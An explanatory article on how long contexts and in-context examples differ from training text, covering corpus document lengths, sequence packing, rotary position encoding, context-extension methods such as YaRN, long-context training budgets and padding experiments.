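# How long contexts and many in-context examples change a language model's behavior in deployment

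## What is a long context, and how does it differ from the text a model was trained on?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its context is the text it has to work from at a given moment, which can include instructions, documents, examples and earlier conversation. Its context window is the most text the context can hold. Developers measure both in tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. Within a few years, context windows have grown from a few thousand tokens to a million. People now give models whole books, large codebases, and tasks that run for hours and fill the context with a record of the model's own work.

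Most training text is far shorter than a long context. This difference matters because training gives a model dispositions, or tendencies to behave in a certain way, such as refusing dangerous requests. A test for a disposition puts little or nothing in the context besides the test prompt, and a long context might weaken or reverse a disposition that looked firm in a short one. Judging whether it does requires knowing what training and context each contribute to the model's output, and how much the training text differs from the text in the context.

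### Weights and context

At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. In symbols this is p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ), where x₁ to xₜ₋₁ are the tokens already in the context, xₜ is the next one, and θ is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. To produce a sentence, the software around the model picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again.

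Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, sets the model's weights. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and compares its prediction at each position with the token that came next. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the true token. It is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. An optimization procedure then changes the weights slightly to reduce the average loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on demonstrations, on people's preferences between answers, or on rewards for completed tasks. The resulting model behaves like an assistant rather than merely continuing web pages.

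When the model goes into use, the weights stop changing. Its behavior can still change a great deal, because the context does. Suppose the context consists of these four lines:

> The soup was cold: blue
> The waiter was charming: green
> We waited an hour for a table: blue
> The pudding was superb:

A capable model will very probably continue with "green". Given only the last line, it would almost never do so, because no convention in the training text makes green the color of praise. The model gets the rule from the three finished examples. Researchers call each example a shot, so this is a three-shot prompt. They call the effect in-context learning, meaning that text in the context changes the model's predictions without changing its weights. The model therefore loses the color code if the user clears the context.

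*Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) places this in a longer statistical tradition. In its notation, a context c maps to adapted parameters θ(c), and the prediction for a new case x is f(x; θ(c)). Some classical methods, such as regression models whose coefficients vary with a measured covariate, define this mapping explicitly, while a language model carries it out implicitly. The notation describes the effect well, but a language model does not store θ(c) as a new set of weights. Theories of in-context learning address whether the model's internal computation resembles a training step.

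In a conversation, the context grows with every turn because the software adds each user message and each reply to the earlier text. The model computes each new token from all of this text, so it can behave differently at the two-hundredth turn than at the first without any training in between.

### How long training documents are

Several open corpora, text collections that anyone can inspect, give a fair idea of what pretraining data look like. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) reports document lengths for seven English corpora built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, based on a random sample of 100,000 documents from each. The range in the last column is the difference in length between the longest and shortest documents in the sample, so it is nearly the length of the longest.

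| Corpus | Median length (tokens) | Mean length (tokens) | Range (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 253 | 477 | 31,188 |
| RefinedWeb | 314 | 624 | 137,104 |
| FineWeb | 410 | 700 | 118,422 |
| Dolma (web part) | 451 | 825 | 132,310 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 597 | 1,059 | 120,240 |
| RedPajama-V2 | 603 | 1,137 | 274,814 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 665 | 1,235 | 153,768 |

The typical training document, then, is a page or less. Freeburg (2026), in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, found similar medians with a different tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens): 244 tokens for C4, 388 for FineWeb and 614 for DCLM. Freeburg acknowledges that seven of the ten original rows in that census came from a run nobody can reproduce now, but confirmed these three web rows by measuring them again.

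Other kinds of text are longer. In the same census, the median is 1,230 tokens for PDFs from the web and 77,297 for the books in Dolma. Whole sittings of the UK parliament have a median of 45,251 tokens and may be the closest open data to a very long conversation. This last median is sensitive to sampling, and reading from the start of a data file instead of from a shuffled sample made it almost eight times lower.

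The share of documents beyond a given length is harder to determine than the median. *The KL3M Data Project* (2025) gives the clearest figures, for a collection of mostly American legal and government documents. In that collection, 17.5% of documents reach 8,000 tokens, 2.4% reach 32,000 and 0.5% reach 100,000. The median is 1,855 tokens and the mean is 6,237, so its documents are long by web standards.

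Published figures for long documents in SlimPajama, a widely used 627-billion-token mixture of web pages, code, papers and books, are hard to reconcile. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) gives the proportion of long documents as 11.3% above 4,000 tokens, 7.4% above 8,000 and 3.2% above 32,000. *Data Engineering for Scaling Language Models to 128K Context* (2024) puts the share above 4,000 at about 30% in its own mixture. Raw counts in *M+* (2025), a paper on long-term memory for language models, show about 18.1 million SlimPajama documents between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens long. Together, those documents must contain at least 130 billion tokens, a fifth of the corpus. But if the average SlimPajama document has about a thousand tokens, as in the longer web corpora above, they are only about 3% of all documents. On the same assumption, roughly 1% of documents exceed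 8,000 tokens and 0.1% exceed 32,000. The larger percentages therefore make sense only as shares of tokens, and perhaps not even then, and the gap between 11.3% and 30% remains unexplained.

A collection made up mostly of short documents can still have much of its text in long ones. *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (Foppiano, 2026) examined 7.9 million PDFs from Common Crawl and found that 3.02% of those with any text held half of all the text. Because models train on tokens, the share of text in long documents is more relevant to what a model learns from than the share of documents that are long. Quoting only the median document length therefore makes training text look shorter than it is.

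Even measured by tokens, though, very long documents make up little of ordinary web text. Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) compared German corpora in *RefinedGAW* and found that documents above 131,072 tokens supply just 0.5 billion of the 381.5 billion tokens in FineWeb2-DE, a general web corpus, or a little over 0.1%. The share is 36% in German Commons, which draws on books and legal sources.

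Some of the shortage of long documents arises before anyone builds a corpus, because Common Crawl keeps only the beginning of a large file. Until March 2025 the limit was one mebibyte. That limit truncated 23% of the PDFs in Foppiano's collection, and those files held 63% of the text. The present limit of five mebibytes would still truncate documents that hold 30% of the text. Some corpus builders go back to the original websites for the full files.

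Books have also become scarcer in open training data. Freeburg reports that their share fell from roughly 15% of The Pile in 2020 to 4.5% of the data for the first LLaMA model in 2023 and 0.2% of Dolma in 2024; the third version of Dolma has no book source. Long PDFs have partly replaced them. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a model with published training data, reports a pool of long documents that includes 97,100 scientific PDFs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens each.

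Long documents in training data tend to cover different subjects from short ones. In the *M+* counts, books make up 0.02% of SlimPajama documents between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens but 41% of those between 64,000 and 128,000. A developer who adds long documents to the training data also adds novels and scientific papers, so a later change in the model's behavior could come from the length or the subject matter.

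A long document is also not always one continuous piece of writing. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports that the longest document in both The Pile and RedPajama is an encyclopedia of the social sciences with over 28 million tokens. An entry near the end of such a work depends very little on an entry 20 million tokens earlier. Idahl and colleagues likewise caution that length alone does not show that their own long documents are coherent.

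### How developers fill a training window

Hardware works best on sequences of equal length, and documents are anything but equal. *Dataset Decomposition* (2024) describes the usual remedy. The developer shuffles the documents, joins them end to end with a special marker between them, and cuts the resulting stream into pieces of a fixed size, 2,048 tokens for the first Llama model and 4,096 for Llama 2. *SkyLadder* (2025) writes one such packed sequence as

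C = Trunc(d₁) ⊕ d₂ ⊕ … ⊕ dₙ₋₁ ⊕ Trunc(dₙ),

where ⊕ means joining and Trunc means that the cut may remove part of the first and last documents. At FineWeb's mean length of 700 tokens, a window of 8,192 tokens holds about a dozen unrelated documents: perhaps a recipe, a football report, half a product page.

Packing also splits up long texts. Freeburg's copy of *Moby-Dick*, without its chapter headings, has 283,267 tokens, so an 8,192-token window breaks it into 35 pieces. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a procedure with 16,000-token windows, in which the developers cut long documents at random points and shuffle the pieces across the whole dataset. A model trained this way may process every chapter of a novel without ever having to predict chapter thirty with chapter one in its context.

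A full 16,000-token training window is therefore not the same as practice with 16,000 tokens of connected text. How the model handles the boundaries between documents depends on attention, the operation that draws on earlier tokens to compute a prediction. With an ordinary causal mask, each position can attend to everything before it in the window, including the unrelated recipe. Little in the recipe helps predict the football report, so training mostly rewards the model for ignoring it. Many developers now block attention between documents altogether. The Beam procedure does this and also restarts the position numbering at each boundary, so a 400-token document in the middle of a window trains the model exactly as it would alone.

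*Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (2024) measured the effect of blocking attention between unrelated documents in the same window. In models with a 2,048-token window, the block lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error on unseen text, from 9.64 to 9.53 and raised reading comprehension from 46.7% to 47.9%, but made summarization slightly worse. These small differences suggest that models learn to disregard most of the unrelated text even without the block. A developer can also fill a window with related documents, and *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) describes a method that finds them with a search engine's ranking formula. This gives the model some practice at using information from one document in the next, as long as the developer doesn't block attention between them.

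A better gauge than window size is the amount of relevant text behind the average prediction. In a document of l tokens the first prediction has nothing before it and the last has l − 1 tokens, so *Dataset Decomposition* defines the average context length over a set of documents as

Σ lᵢ(lᵢ − 1) / (2 Σ lᵢ).

The average context depends on the square of each document's length, so long documents dominate it. Take 250 documents of 400 tokens and one of 100,000. The median length is 400 tokens and the mean is about 800, but the average context is roughly 25,000 tokens, almost entirely because of the one long document. Real web text has too few such documents to have this effect, and training windows cut up the ones it has. For RefinedWeb, divided into sequences of at most 8,192 tokens, the average context is 1,018 tokens, about an eighth of the maximum. This figure is somewhat low because the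 method used to produce it splits documents into pieces whose lengths are powers of two, but the order of magnitude is clear.

Packing is also used in post-training. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* joins separate conversations at random into chunks of 64,000 tokens for its training on demonstrations. Each chunk is as long as an extended working session, but it contains many shorter conversations instead of one long one.

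### What deployment adds

Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025) report in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* that early pretraining usually uses a context window of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. Developers then train on longer sequences for a small share of the total tokens. According to the survey, DeepSeek-V3's general pretraining used 14.8 trillion tokens, and its later training at lengths of 32,000 and 128,000 used 120 billion, less than 1% of the total. For Apple's foundation model, the stage at 32,000 tokens was about 1.4% of the total. Much of the text in such a stage may still be short. The Olmo 3 recipe, for example, mixes 34% long-document data with 66% short data.

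Context windows are now much longer than typical web documents. Google announced a one-million-token window for Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024, and OpenAI and Anthropic followed in 2025 with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, so windows of this size are no longer new in 2026. Filling one would take about 2,400 documents of FineWeb's median length. None of the 700,000 web documents behind the table above would fill a third of such a window.

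A window only sets the maximum length of a context. A chat of ten messages with 300 tokens each comes to 3,000 tokens, which fits within the windows used in early pretraining. An agent, a model that does a task by issuing commands and reading the results, fills its context much faster. If each command and its output take 1,500 tokens, a hundred steps take 150,000. How far a deployment departs from the training text depends on how people use it, and for many brief chats there may be no difference in length.

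A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. For long contexts, the term covers several differences that are easy to confuse.

One difference is length itself. A user who asks for a summary of a 200,000-token novel gives the model a familiar kind of prose, but more of it at once than the model usually saw in training. *Dataset Decomposition* trained one-billion-parameter models on the same amount of text in different mixtures of sequence length, then asked them questions whose answer was in one of 10, 20 or 30 documents in the context. A model trained on sequences of up to 2,048 tokens answered 23.5% correctly with 10 documents and 0.4% with 20 or 30. One trained on the natural mixture, with sequences of up to 8,192 tokens, scored 26.7%, 20.7% and 18.5%. The two were nearly equal on standard short benchmarks, at 53.1% and 54.0%,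 so short tests would not have revealed the failure. These models were small and had no later training stage to extend the context they could handle, so current systems should not be expected to fail at the same length. The experiment also tested only the ability to find an answer, not whether a long context changes a model's dispositions.

Even a short context can hold many examples of one behavior. Two hundred question-and-answer pairs of 40 tokens each make 8,000 tokens, which is no more than an ordinary training window. Training text contains similar repetition within documents such as glossaries, exam papers, tables and lists of frequently asked questions, and a model that picks up the pattern predicts the next entry better. The repetition rarely continues from one document to the next, because training windows are packed with documents at random. A run of two hundred exchanges in which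 an assistant does what post-training taught the model to avoid is presumably rarer still. If such a run changes the model's behavior, the cause may be the evidence in the examples rather than the length, and the same number of tokens of *Moby-Dick* might not have that effect.

A context in deployment also differs from pretraining text because the model wrote some of it. During pretraining, every prediction follows text that already existed. If the model assigns a high probability to the wrong word, the loss goes up, but that word never enters the context. In deployment, an early mistake, a tone, or a decision to take a shortcut stays in the context and can influence whatever follows. Post-training with rewards does expose the model to its own output, but only for the length of a training episode. The difference in authorship can appear in a context of two hundred tokens, once the model has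 answered and the user has asked a second question.

Each of these differences has to be tested separately. To test the effect of length, an experimenter can keep the task fixed and add irrelevant text. To test the effect of the examples, they can hold the length constant and vary how many examples show the behavior. To test the effect of the model's own output, they can compare a transcript the model produced with one of equal length and similar content from another source. A long agent session combines all three differences, because it runs to many thousands of tokens, repeats the same kinds of action, and consists largely of the model's own work. If an agent starts to behave differently after several hours, an experimenter cannot tell from the session alone which difference was responsible.

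## How is a model trained on short text made to accept long contexts?

A model trained on windows of a few thousand tokens usually stops working when it receives several times as many, unless it is modified. Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, trained a three-billion-parameter model on sequences of 4,096 tokens and tested it on RULER, a benchmark of synthetic tasks such as finding a stated fact in filler text or counting words. The model scored 46.2% at its training length, 0.14% at twice that length and 0.01% at four times.

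A model trained on short text handles long contexts poorly, mostly because of how it represents position. Context extension usually addresses this by changing the position encoding and training the model further on longer sequences.

### Position as rotation

Attention compares vectors. For each token, the model computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of d numbers. To process one token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token up to that point (it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results) and divides by √d. These are the scores. The softmax function then turns them into weights that add up to one:

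weight of token n = exp(scoreₙ) / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ).

The output is the average of the values using these weights. A large model does this many times in parallel in every layer, and each copy is called an attention head.

A dot product alone does not depend on where the two tokens stand in the text. Rotary position embedding (RoPE), which most current models use, adds that information. It treats the d numbers of a query or key as d/2 pairs, each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates each point around the origin. Pair i at position m turns through the angle

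m · b^(−2i/d), for i = 0, 1, …, d/2 − 1,

where the base b is a constant, originally 10,000. Turning two points through the same angle leaves their dot product unchanged, so the score between a query at position m and a key at position n depends on position only through the distance m − n. A head that learns to attend to the previous token can therefore do so at position 10 and at position 3,000.

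The pairs turn at very different speeds, so the fast ones can distinguish neighboring tokens and the slow ones can distinguish near tokens from distant ones. For example, a model might have a training window of 4,096 tokens and a head with d = 128 and b = 10,000. Pair 0 then turns by one radian, about 57 degrees, with every token and completes a circle every 6.3 tokens. The number of tokens a pair takes to complete a circle is its wavelength. Pair 63, the slowest, has a wavelength of 2π × 10,000^(126/128), or about 54,400 tokens.

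Within the training window, pair 63 covers only about 27 degrees of its circle, but by position 32,768 it has turned about 217 degrees. If a query and a key point in the same direction in this pair before rotation, the pair's contribution to the score is proportional to the cosine of the angle between them after rotation. That cosine falls from 1 to 0.89 across the training window and is −0.80 at 217 degrees. A match that always raised the score during training now lowers it, and training never adjusted the weights for that case. Pair 0 avoids this problem because it turns 652 times in 4,096 tokens and passes through every part of its circle.

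Unfamiliar angles explain why performance suffers, but not why it collapses so suddenly. Wertheimer and colleagues trace the collapse to the first token of the text. Attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve still has to put its weight somewhere. In practice, it puts most of it on the first token, which carries almost no information. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. In Llama-3-8B and two other models, a head's keys and queries form two tight clusters on roughly opposite sides of the origin, so most of their dot products are negative. The first token's key is a very short vector, so its dot products are close to zero, which makes them the highest when the head has nothing useful to retrieve.

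Beyond the training length, rotation spreads the two clusters out until they overlap. Some irrelevant keys then get large positive scores and take attention away from the sink. In Llama-3-8B, the sink's share of attention stays stable up to the training length of about 8,000 tokens and then falls towards zero, so the heads mix in text they would otherwise ignore.

This account rests partly on observation, but the researchers also used it to design a fix. They trained a model in which only half of the dimensions rotate, all fast enough to complete at least two circles within the training window. With a length-dependent adjustment to the scores, the three-billion-parameter version reached 42.0% at 16,000 tokens. As the account predicts, results at that length were much worse when half of the dimensions rotated at the usual speeds (0.03%) or when all of the dimensions rotated fast (5.1%).

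### Slowing the rotation

Training a new model is expensive, so most extension methods change the rotation speeds in an existing one. The simplest method, position interpolation, divides every position by the extension factor s before computing the angles. Extending the example from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens makes s equal to 8, so position 32,768 gets the angles that position 4,096 had before, and pair 63 is back at 27 degrees.

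Interpolation makes neighboring tokens harder to tell apart in the fast pairs. In pair 0, they used to differ by 57 degrees and now differ by 7. A head that attends to the previous token must distinguish a distance of one from a distance of two using an eighth of the angle it was trained with. This can worsen performance on short texts, which the model already handled without interpolation.

Raising the base b slows later pairs more than earlier ones. Pair 0 still turns by one radian per token, because b⁰ = 1. In 2023, the Reddit user bloc97 proposed setting the new base to b · s^(d/(d−2)). This method became known as NTK-aware interpolation, after the neural tangent kernel, a theory of what neural networks learn easily. In the example, the new base is about 82,700, so pair 63 turns eight times more slowly.

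This formula does not slow some of the moderately slow pairs enough. Pair 46 completes 0.87 of a circle in 4,096 tokens, so some of its angles never occurred in training. The new base slows it by a factor of only 4.6, so by position 32,768 it has completed one and a half circles and passed through those missing angles. A base of about 180,000 would keep every pair in the example within the angles covered in training, but it would slow pair 63 by a factor of 17, when a factor of 8 would be enough.

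Developers who train further at the new length often raise the base much more. Mo and colleagues report that InternLM2's base went from 50,000 to 1 million, and the million-token version of Qwen2.5 used up to 10 million. But a high base does not protect a model by itself. The model that fell from 46.2% to 0.14% had a base of 500,000 from the start. A higher base also makes the slow pairs cover less of their circles during training.

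NTK-by-parts, a later refinement, treats each pair according to how many circles it completes in the original training window. Call this number r, the window length divided by the pair's wavelength. The usual thresholds are 1 and 32. If r is above 32, the pair keeps its speed. If r is below 1, the pair has never completed a circle, and the method slows it by the full factor s. In between, it blends the two. If θ is the old speed, the new speed is

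(1 − γ) · θ/s + γ · θ, with γ = (r − 1)/31.

In the example, pairs 0 to 20 keep their speed, pairs 46 to 63 turn eight times more slowly, and pairs 21 to 45 get a blend of the two. The last three columns below show how many times more slowly a pair turns under each method.

| Pair | Wavelength (tokens) | Circles in 4,096 tokens | Position interpolation | Base of 82,700 | NTK-by-parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
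| 0 | 6.3 | 652 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 112 | 37 | 8 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 32 | 628 | 6.5 | 8 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 46 | 4,710 | 0.87 | 8 | 4.6 | 8 |
| 63 | 54,400 | 0.08 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

YaRN (short for "yet another RoPE extension") uses these speeds and adds a correction to the softmax. A longer context divides the same total weight among more tokens. Suppose exp(score) is 4,000 times larger for one relevant token than for each irrelevant one. The relevant token then gets half of the weight among 4,000 irrelevant tokens, but only a ninth among 32,000.

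YaRN counters this by dividing all scores by a temperature t, where √(1/t) = 0.1 ln s + 1. For s = 8, t is about 0.69, so every score grows by a factor of 1.46. The ratio of 4,000 becomes about 180,000, so the relevant token gets 85% of the weight among 32,000 others. Real scores are far less uniform than in this example. The formula is an empirical fit to several Llama models and has no derivation. YaRN adds no new parameters, and software can apply the temperature by multiplying every query and key by 1.21.

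YaRN can work without further training. It raised the score of the small model of Wertheimer and colleagues from 0.14% to 45.1% at 8,000 tokens and from 0.01% to 40.1% at 16,000. It did less well on a larger extension. In *AdaRoPE*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) applied it to Llama-3-8B, which has an 8,000-token window, with a target of 64,000 tokens. The model scored 66.8% on RULER at 32,000 tokens but only 12.8% at 64,000. Its score on short inputs also fell, from 82.4% to 75.8% at 8,000 tokens.

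Wang and colleagues argue that YaRN is wrong to change every attention head in the same way. In Llama-3-8B, they measured one head that spreads its attention over hundreds of tokens, and over more as the text grows, and another that concentrates on one or two tokens at any length. The first head has to attend across a longer distance in a longer context, but slower rotation may only blur the second head's attention. The researchers trained only the rotation speeds and temperature, separately for each head, on 100 samples of books. The score at 64,000 tokens rose from 12.8% to 51.9%, and the drop in score at 8,000 tokens nearly disappeared.

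The method typically adds only 10,000 to 50,000 trainable parameters to a model, so poor position settings caused much of the apparent inability to handle 64,000 tokens. This wasn't true of SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. After the same treatment, it scored only 15.8% at 64,000 tokens, and its score at 8,000 tokens fell by 18 points.

Instead of using a fixed formula, LongRoPE searches for a separate slowing factor for each pair, and it can leave the first few tokens of the text at their original speed. Llama 4 Scout uses no rotation or other position encoding in some of its layers. Mo and colleagues list its training length as 256,000 tokens and its reported maximum as about 10 million.

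Memory is a further obstacle, because the software has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Many models therefore let most layers attend only to a sliding window of recent text. Gemma 3 has five such layers for every layer that attends to the whole context. Mehta, Yin and Durrett (2026), in *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning*, describe the arrangement in the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3, where 24 of 32 layers use a sliding window. Distances inside the window don't grow with the context, so those layers keep ordinary RoPE. The other eight use YaRN with a factor of 8, and only they can attend directly to the beginning of a long session.

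### The long-context training stage

New angles are only a starting point. Developers then train the model at longer lengths, normally after general pretraining and before post-training.

DeepSeek-V3's developers did less than 1% of its pretraining at longer lengths. They used YaRN to extend the context window from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens and then to 128,000, in two phases of 60 billion tokens each.

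Training at the far end of the window is even rarer. A prediction can have more than 32,000 tokens of text before it only in the last three quarters of a second-phase sequence. At most 45 billion predictions, or 0.3% of the total, fall there. The number is lower if the developers packed several shorter documents into some of the sequences.

Qwen3 was trained on 30 trillion tokens of general text, then 5 trillion tokens of higher-quality text in sequences of 4,000 tokens, and finally roughly 500 billion tokens in a long-context stage. In the long-context stage, three quarters of the text was between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens long and the rest between 4,000 and 16,000. Its developers reached the advertised 128,000 tokens by adding YaRN and a related technique, dual chunk attention, when the model runs. A 100,000-token context is therefore about three times as long as the longest sequence in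 any of the three stages.

The shares in this table follow from the token counts that Mo and colleagues collected.

| Model | Tokens before the longer stage | Tokens at longer lengths | Longest length in that stage | Share of all pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan-Large | 7.35 trillion | 10 billion | 256,000 | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion | 120 billion | 128,000 | 0.8% |
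| Qwen3 | 35 trillion | about 500 billion | 32,000 | 1.4% |
| Pangu Pro MoE | 9.6 trillion | 3.4 trillion | 32,000 | 26% |

Llama 3 405B falls between the last two, with 800 billion tokens or about 5%. The model with the longest window in the table has the smallest share, so window size is a poor guide to how much training a model has had at that length. Pangu Pro MoE is unusual because it has no separate long-context stage. Its developers ran the last quarter of pretraining at 32,000 tokens. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the developers of the leading closed models do not publish comparable figures.

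The long-context stage of training can include short documents as well as long ones. Hunyuan-Large used 25% naturally long text, from books and code, and 75% text of ordinary length. About a third of the Olmo 3 mix came from long documents. Phi-4 used 250 billion tokens to extend its context to 16,000 tokens, but 175 billion of these repeated data from earlier stages. Developers keep the short text because training on long documents alone can make a model worse. The Phi-4 developers also found that naturally long documents worked better than short ones joined together, presumably because the earlier documents in a joined sequence seldom help the model predict the later ones.

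### Long material in post-training

None of these token budgets include post-training, though some developers also use long material at that stage. Mehta and colleagues describe training on long instruction-following data as one established way to extend a model's context. Developers can also add long questions and answers earlier. For MiniMax-01, a model for contexts of up to 4 million tokens, long question-answering data made up about 10% of the data late in pretraining.

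However, good scores may not require long post-training data. In *Shuffle the Context*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on books and code in sequences of 256,000 tokens, then gave it one pass over Tülu 3, a general collection of instructions and answers. For the model given the conventional version of the long training, the RULER score went from 74.5% before instruction training to 75.5% after it at 128,000 tokens, and from 67.0% to 64.4% at 256,000, so the model kept most of its ability to retrieve information. A developer who looks only at such scores has little reason to include long conversations in post-training.

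Long agent sessions train different behavior from long documents. A question about a 60,000-token report trains the model to find something and answer once, while a session of two hundred commands trains it to keep acting on a growing record of its own work, with the reward determining which conduct is favored. Extensive training on long documents therefore doesn't show that a model has had much practice at long sessions. The length of these training sessions probably affects how an agent behaves after several hours more than any number in the table above. Mo and colleagues give no figures for them because their survey ends before post-training.

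### Results beyond the trained length

People also use models at lengths that no training stage reached, and two papers from 2026 measured how well extension holds up there.

Li and colleagues began with the conventional method. They raised the RoPE base of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 8 million and trained the model on 4 billion tokens of books in 64,000-token sequences. It averaged 85.2 on RULER at 32,000 tokens and 57.3 at 64,000. With YaRN extending its context further, it scored 42.0 at 128,000 tokens and 23.9 at 256,000. These last two scores also appear to be RULER averages, like the paper's other main scores.

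Their own method processes each training sequence twice. The first time, the tokens have their normal positions. The second time, the software adds a random number to every position after a randomly chosen point, so the earlier text seems further away than it is. In addition to the usual loss, training penalizes differences between the two sets of predictions. The words are the same both times, so the penalty pushes the model to rely less on exact distances. With this method, Llama scored 59.4 at 128,000 tokens and 44.7 at 256,000.

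On Llama, the gain is smaller when measured against PoSE, an older method that also inserts gaps into the positions but trains on the result without comparing predictions. PoSE reached 58.2 and 43.2, so most of the improvement seems to come simply from varying the positions. On Qwen3-4B, which had trained at 256,000 tokens, the conventional recipe did better than it had on Llama, scoring 58.1 at 512,000 tokens and 45.3 at a million. The new method raised these scores to 60.7 and 50.4, while PoSE did not help. A model trained at a longer length evidently gains less from this kind of training.

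Randomized YaRN, the method of Mehta and colleagues, applies a similar idea to short training data. A sequence of 8,000 tokens gets 8,000 positions drawn at random from a larger range and sorted, so the order stays correct but the gaps between tokens vary. The range grows during training. The researchers used the method for light fine-tuning on three benchmarks. In BABILong, the model must find where an object was from a few statements about people moving objects, hidden in the text of books. In MRCR, it must repeat one particular reply word for word from a long conversation with several near-identical requests. LongBench v2 has multiple-choice questions about real documents. The table gives the scores of Qwen2.5-7B, which has a native window of 32,000 tokens.

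| Method | BABILong, 128,000 tokens | MRCR, 64,000–128,000 | LongBench v2, 64,000–128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 18.7 | 5.6 | 32.3 |
| No fine-tuning, YaRN when tested | 21.3 | 11.4 | 30.8 |
| Fine-tuning with YaRN | 67.2 | 44.1 | 36.9 |
| Randomized YaRN | 83.9 | 68.8 | 38.5 |

Most of the jump on BABILong between the second and third rows comes from fine-tuning teaching the model the task, not from better handling of length. Without fine-tuning, the model scored below 30% even on short versions. The last two rows make the fairer comparison, and in it random positions had a clear advantage on the two synthetic benchmarks. On LongBench v2 the difference is one question out of 65. Olmo 3 gained more on the real documents, from 35.8% to 41.8%, but that is only four questions out of 67.

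For Qwen2.5-7B on BABILong and MRCR, the random positions never exceeded 16,000, well inside the window the model already had. The usual explanation for such gains, that the model trains on distances it will meet later, therefore does not fit this experiment well, and the improvement at 128,000 tokens must have another source. Irregular gaps may keep the model from tying a newly learned skill to the exact distances in its training examples, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues. If so, a skill learned only in short texts may fail in long ones even though the model's position encoding works there. Whether the same is true of a disposition such as refusing dangerous requests would need separate testing.

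### What the tests measure

Developers judge context extension by prediction error on long text and by tasks with checkable answers, such as finding a fact, tracking an object or reproducing a reply. They also check that short-text abilities survive. Li and colleagues, for example, report that conventional training on long text lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, from 64.7% to 61.7% and raised its score on a test of everyday reasoning. They started with a model that had already gone through post-training and adjusted all its weights on 4 billion tokens of books. That could also have changed how readily the model refuses harmful requests at any length, but neither their paper nor the other three extension experiments include a test of refusal.

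Even MRCR, which looks like a long chat, measures only how closely the model copies an earlier reply. A model could get a perfect score and still become ruder, more compliant or more careless as the conversation goes on. A model can also lose track of a fact deep in a long context and still refuse the same requests it refused at the start.

One category of HELMET, a benchmark of more practical long-context tasks, comes close to measuring conduct because it requires the model to learn a task from examples in the context. At 64,000 tokens, the conventionally trained Llama scored 86.3 in this category, against 30.3 for questions about long documents and 1.5 for ranking search results. The tasks differ in difficulty, so the scores are not directly comparable. Still, a model that handles most of a long context badly can evidently be good at picking up a pattern that runs through it, and nothing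 in the extension methods limits that ability to patterns its developers would approve of.

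## Does length alone change what a model does?

To test the effect of length alone, an experimenter keeps the task fixed and adds more and more irrelevant text, or padding. Any change in the answers must then come from the padding.

Padding still does several things at once. Its content may distract the model, it puts distance between the facts and the question, and it adds tokens that compete for attention. The most useful experiments test these effects separately.

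### Padding a problem the model can solve

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, added padding to four types of task: school math problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU), short programming exercises (HumanEval), and a toy task in which the model adds up three of 50 variables whose values it is given. The facts came first, then the padding, then the question. In separate runs, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question, and counted a single wrong character as a failure.

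With essays as padding, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, about as many as without padding, but its accuracy on the same problems fell by 24 points. On the addition task, its score fell by 59 points from 96% at about 7,000 tokens, while recitation fell by only 8 points.

Essays can distract a model, so the researchers replaced them with blank space. Llama and a second small model, Mistral-7B, still lost at least 7 points on every task at 30,000 tokens, and Llama lost 48 on the addition task. The researchers then blocked attention to the padding, so the model computed its answer from the same words as in the short version, but with the facts further from the question. The table shows the change in score, in points, with 30,000 blocked tokens between the facts and the question.

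| Task | Llama, no padding | Change | Mistral, no padding | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three variables | 97.0 | −50.0 | 66.0 | −34.0 |
| GSM8K | 86.1 | −19.6 | 64.5 | −15.1 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | −21.1 | 53.8 | −11.8 |
| HumanEval | 57.3 | −50.0 | 34.8 | −7.9 |

These losses come from distance alone. Llama's window is 128,000 tokens, so they differ from the collapse that Wertheimer and colleagues traced to inputs longer than any in training. In a further test, the researchers put the blank space before the facts, which kept the facts next to the question. Scores still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral, so the extra tokens themselves must have lowered them, perhaps by taking up some of the attention.

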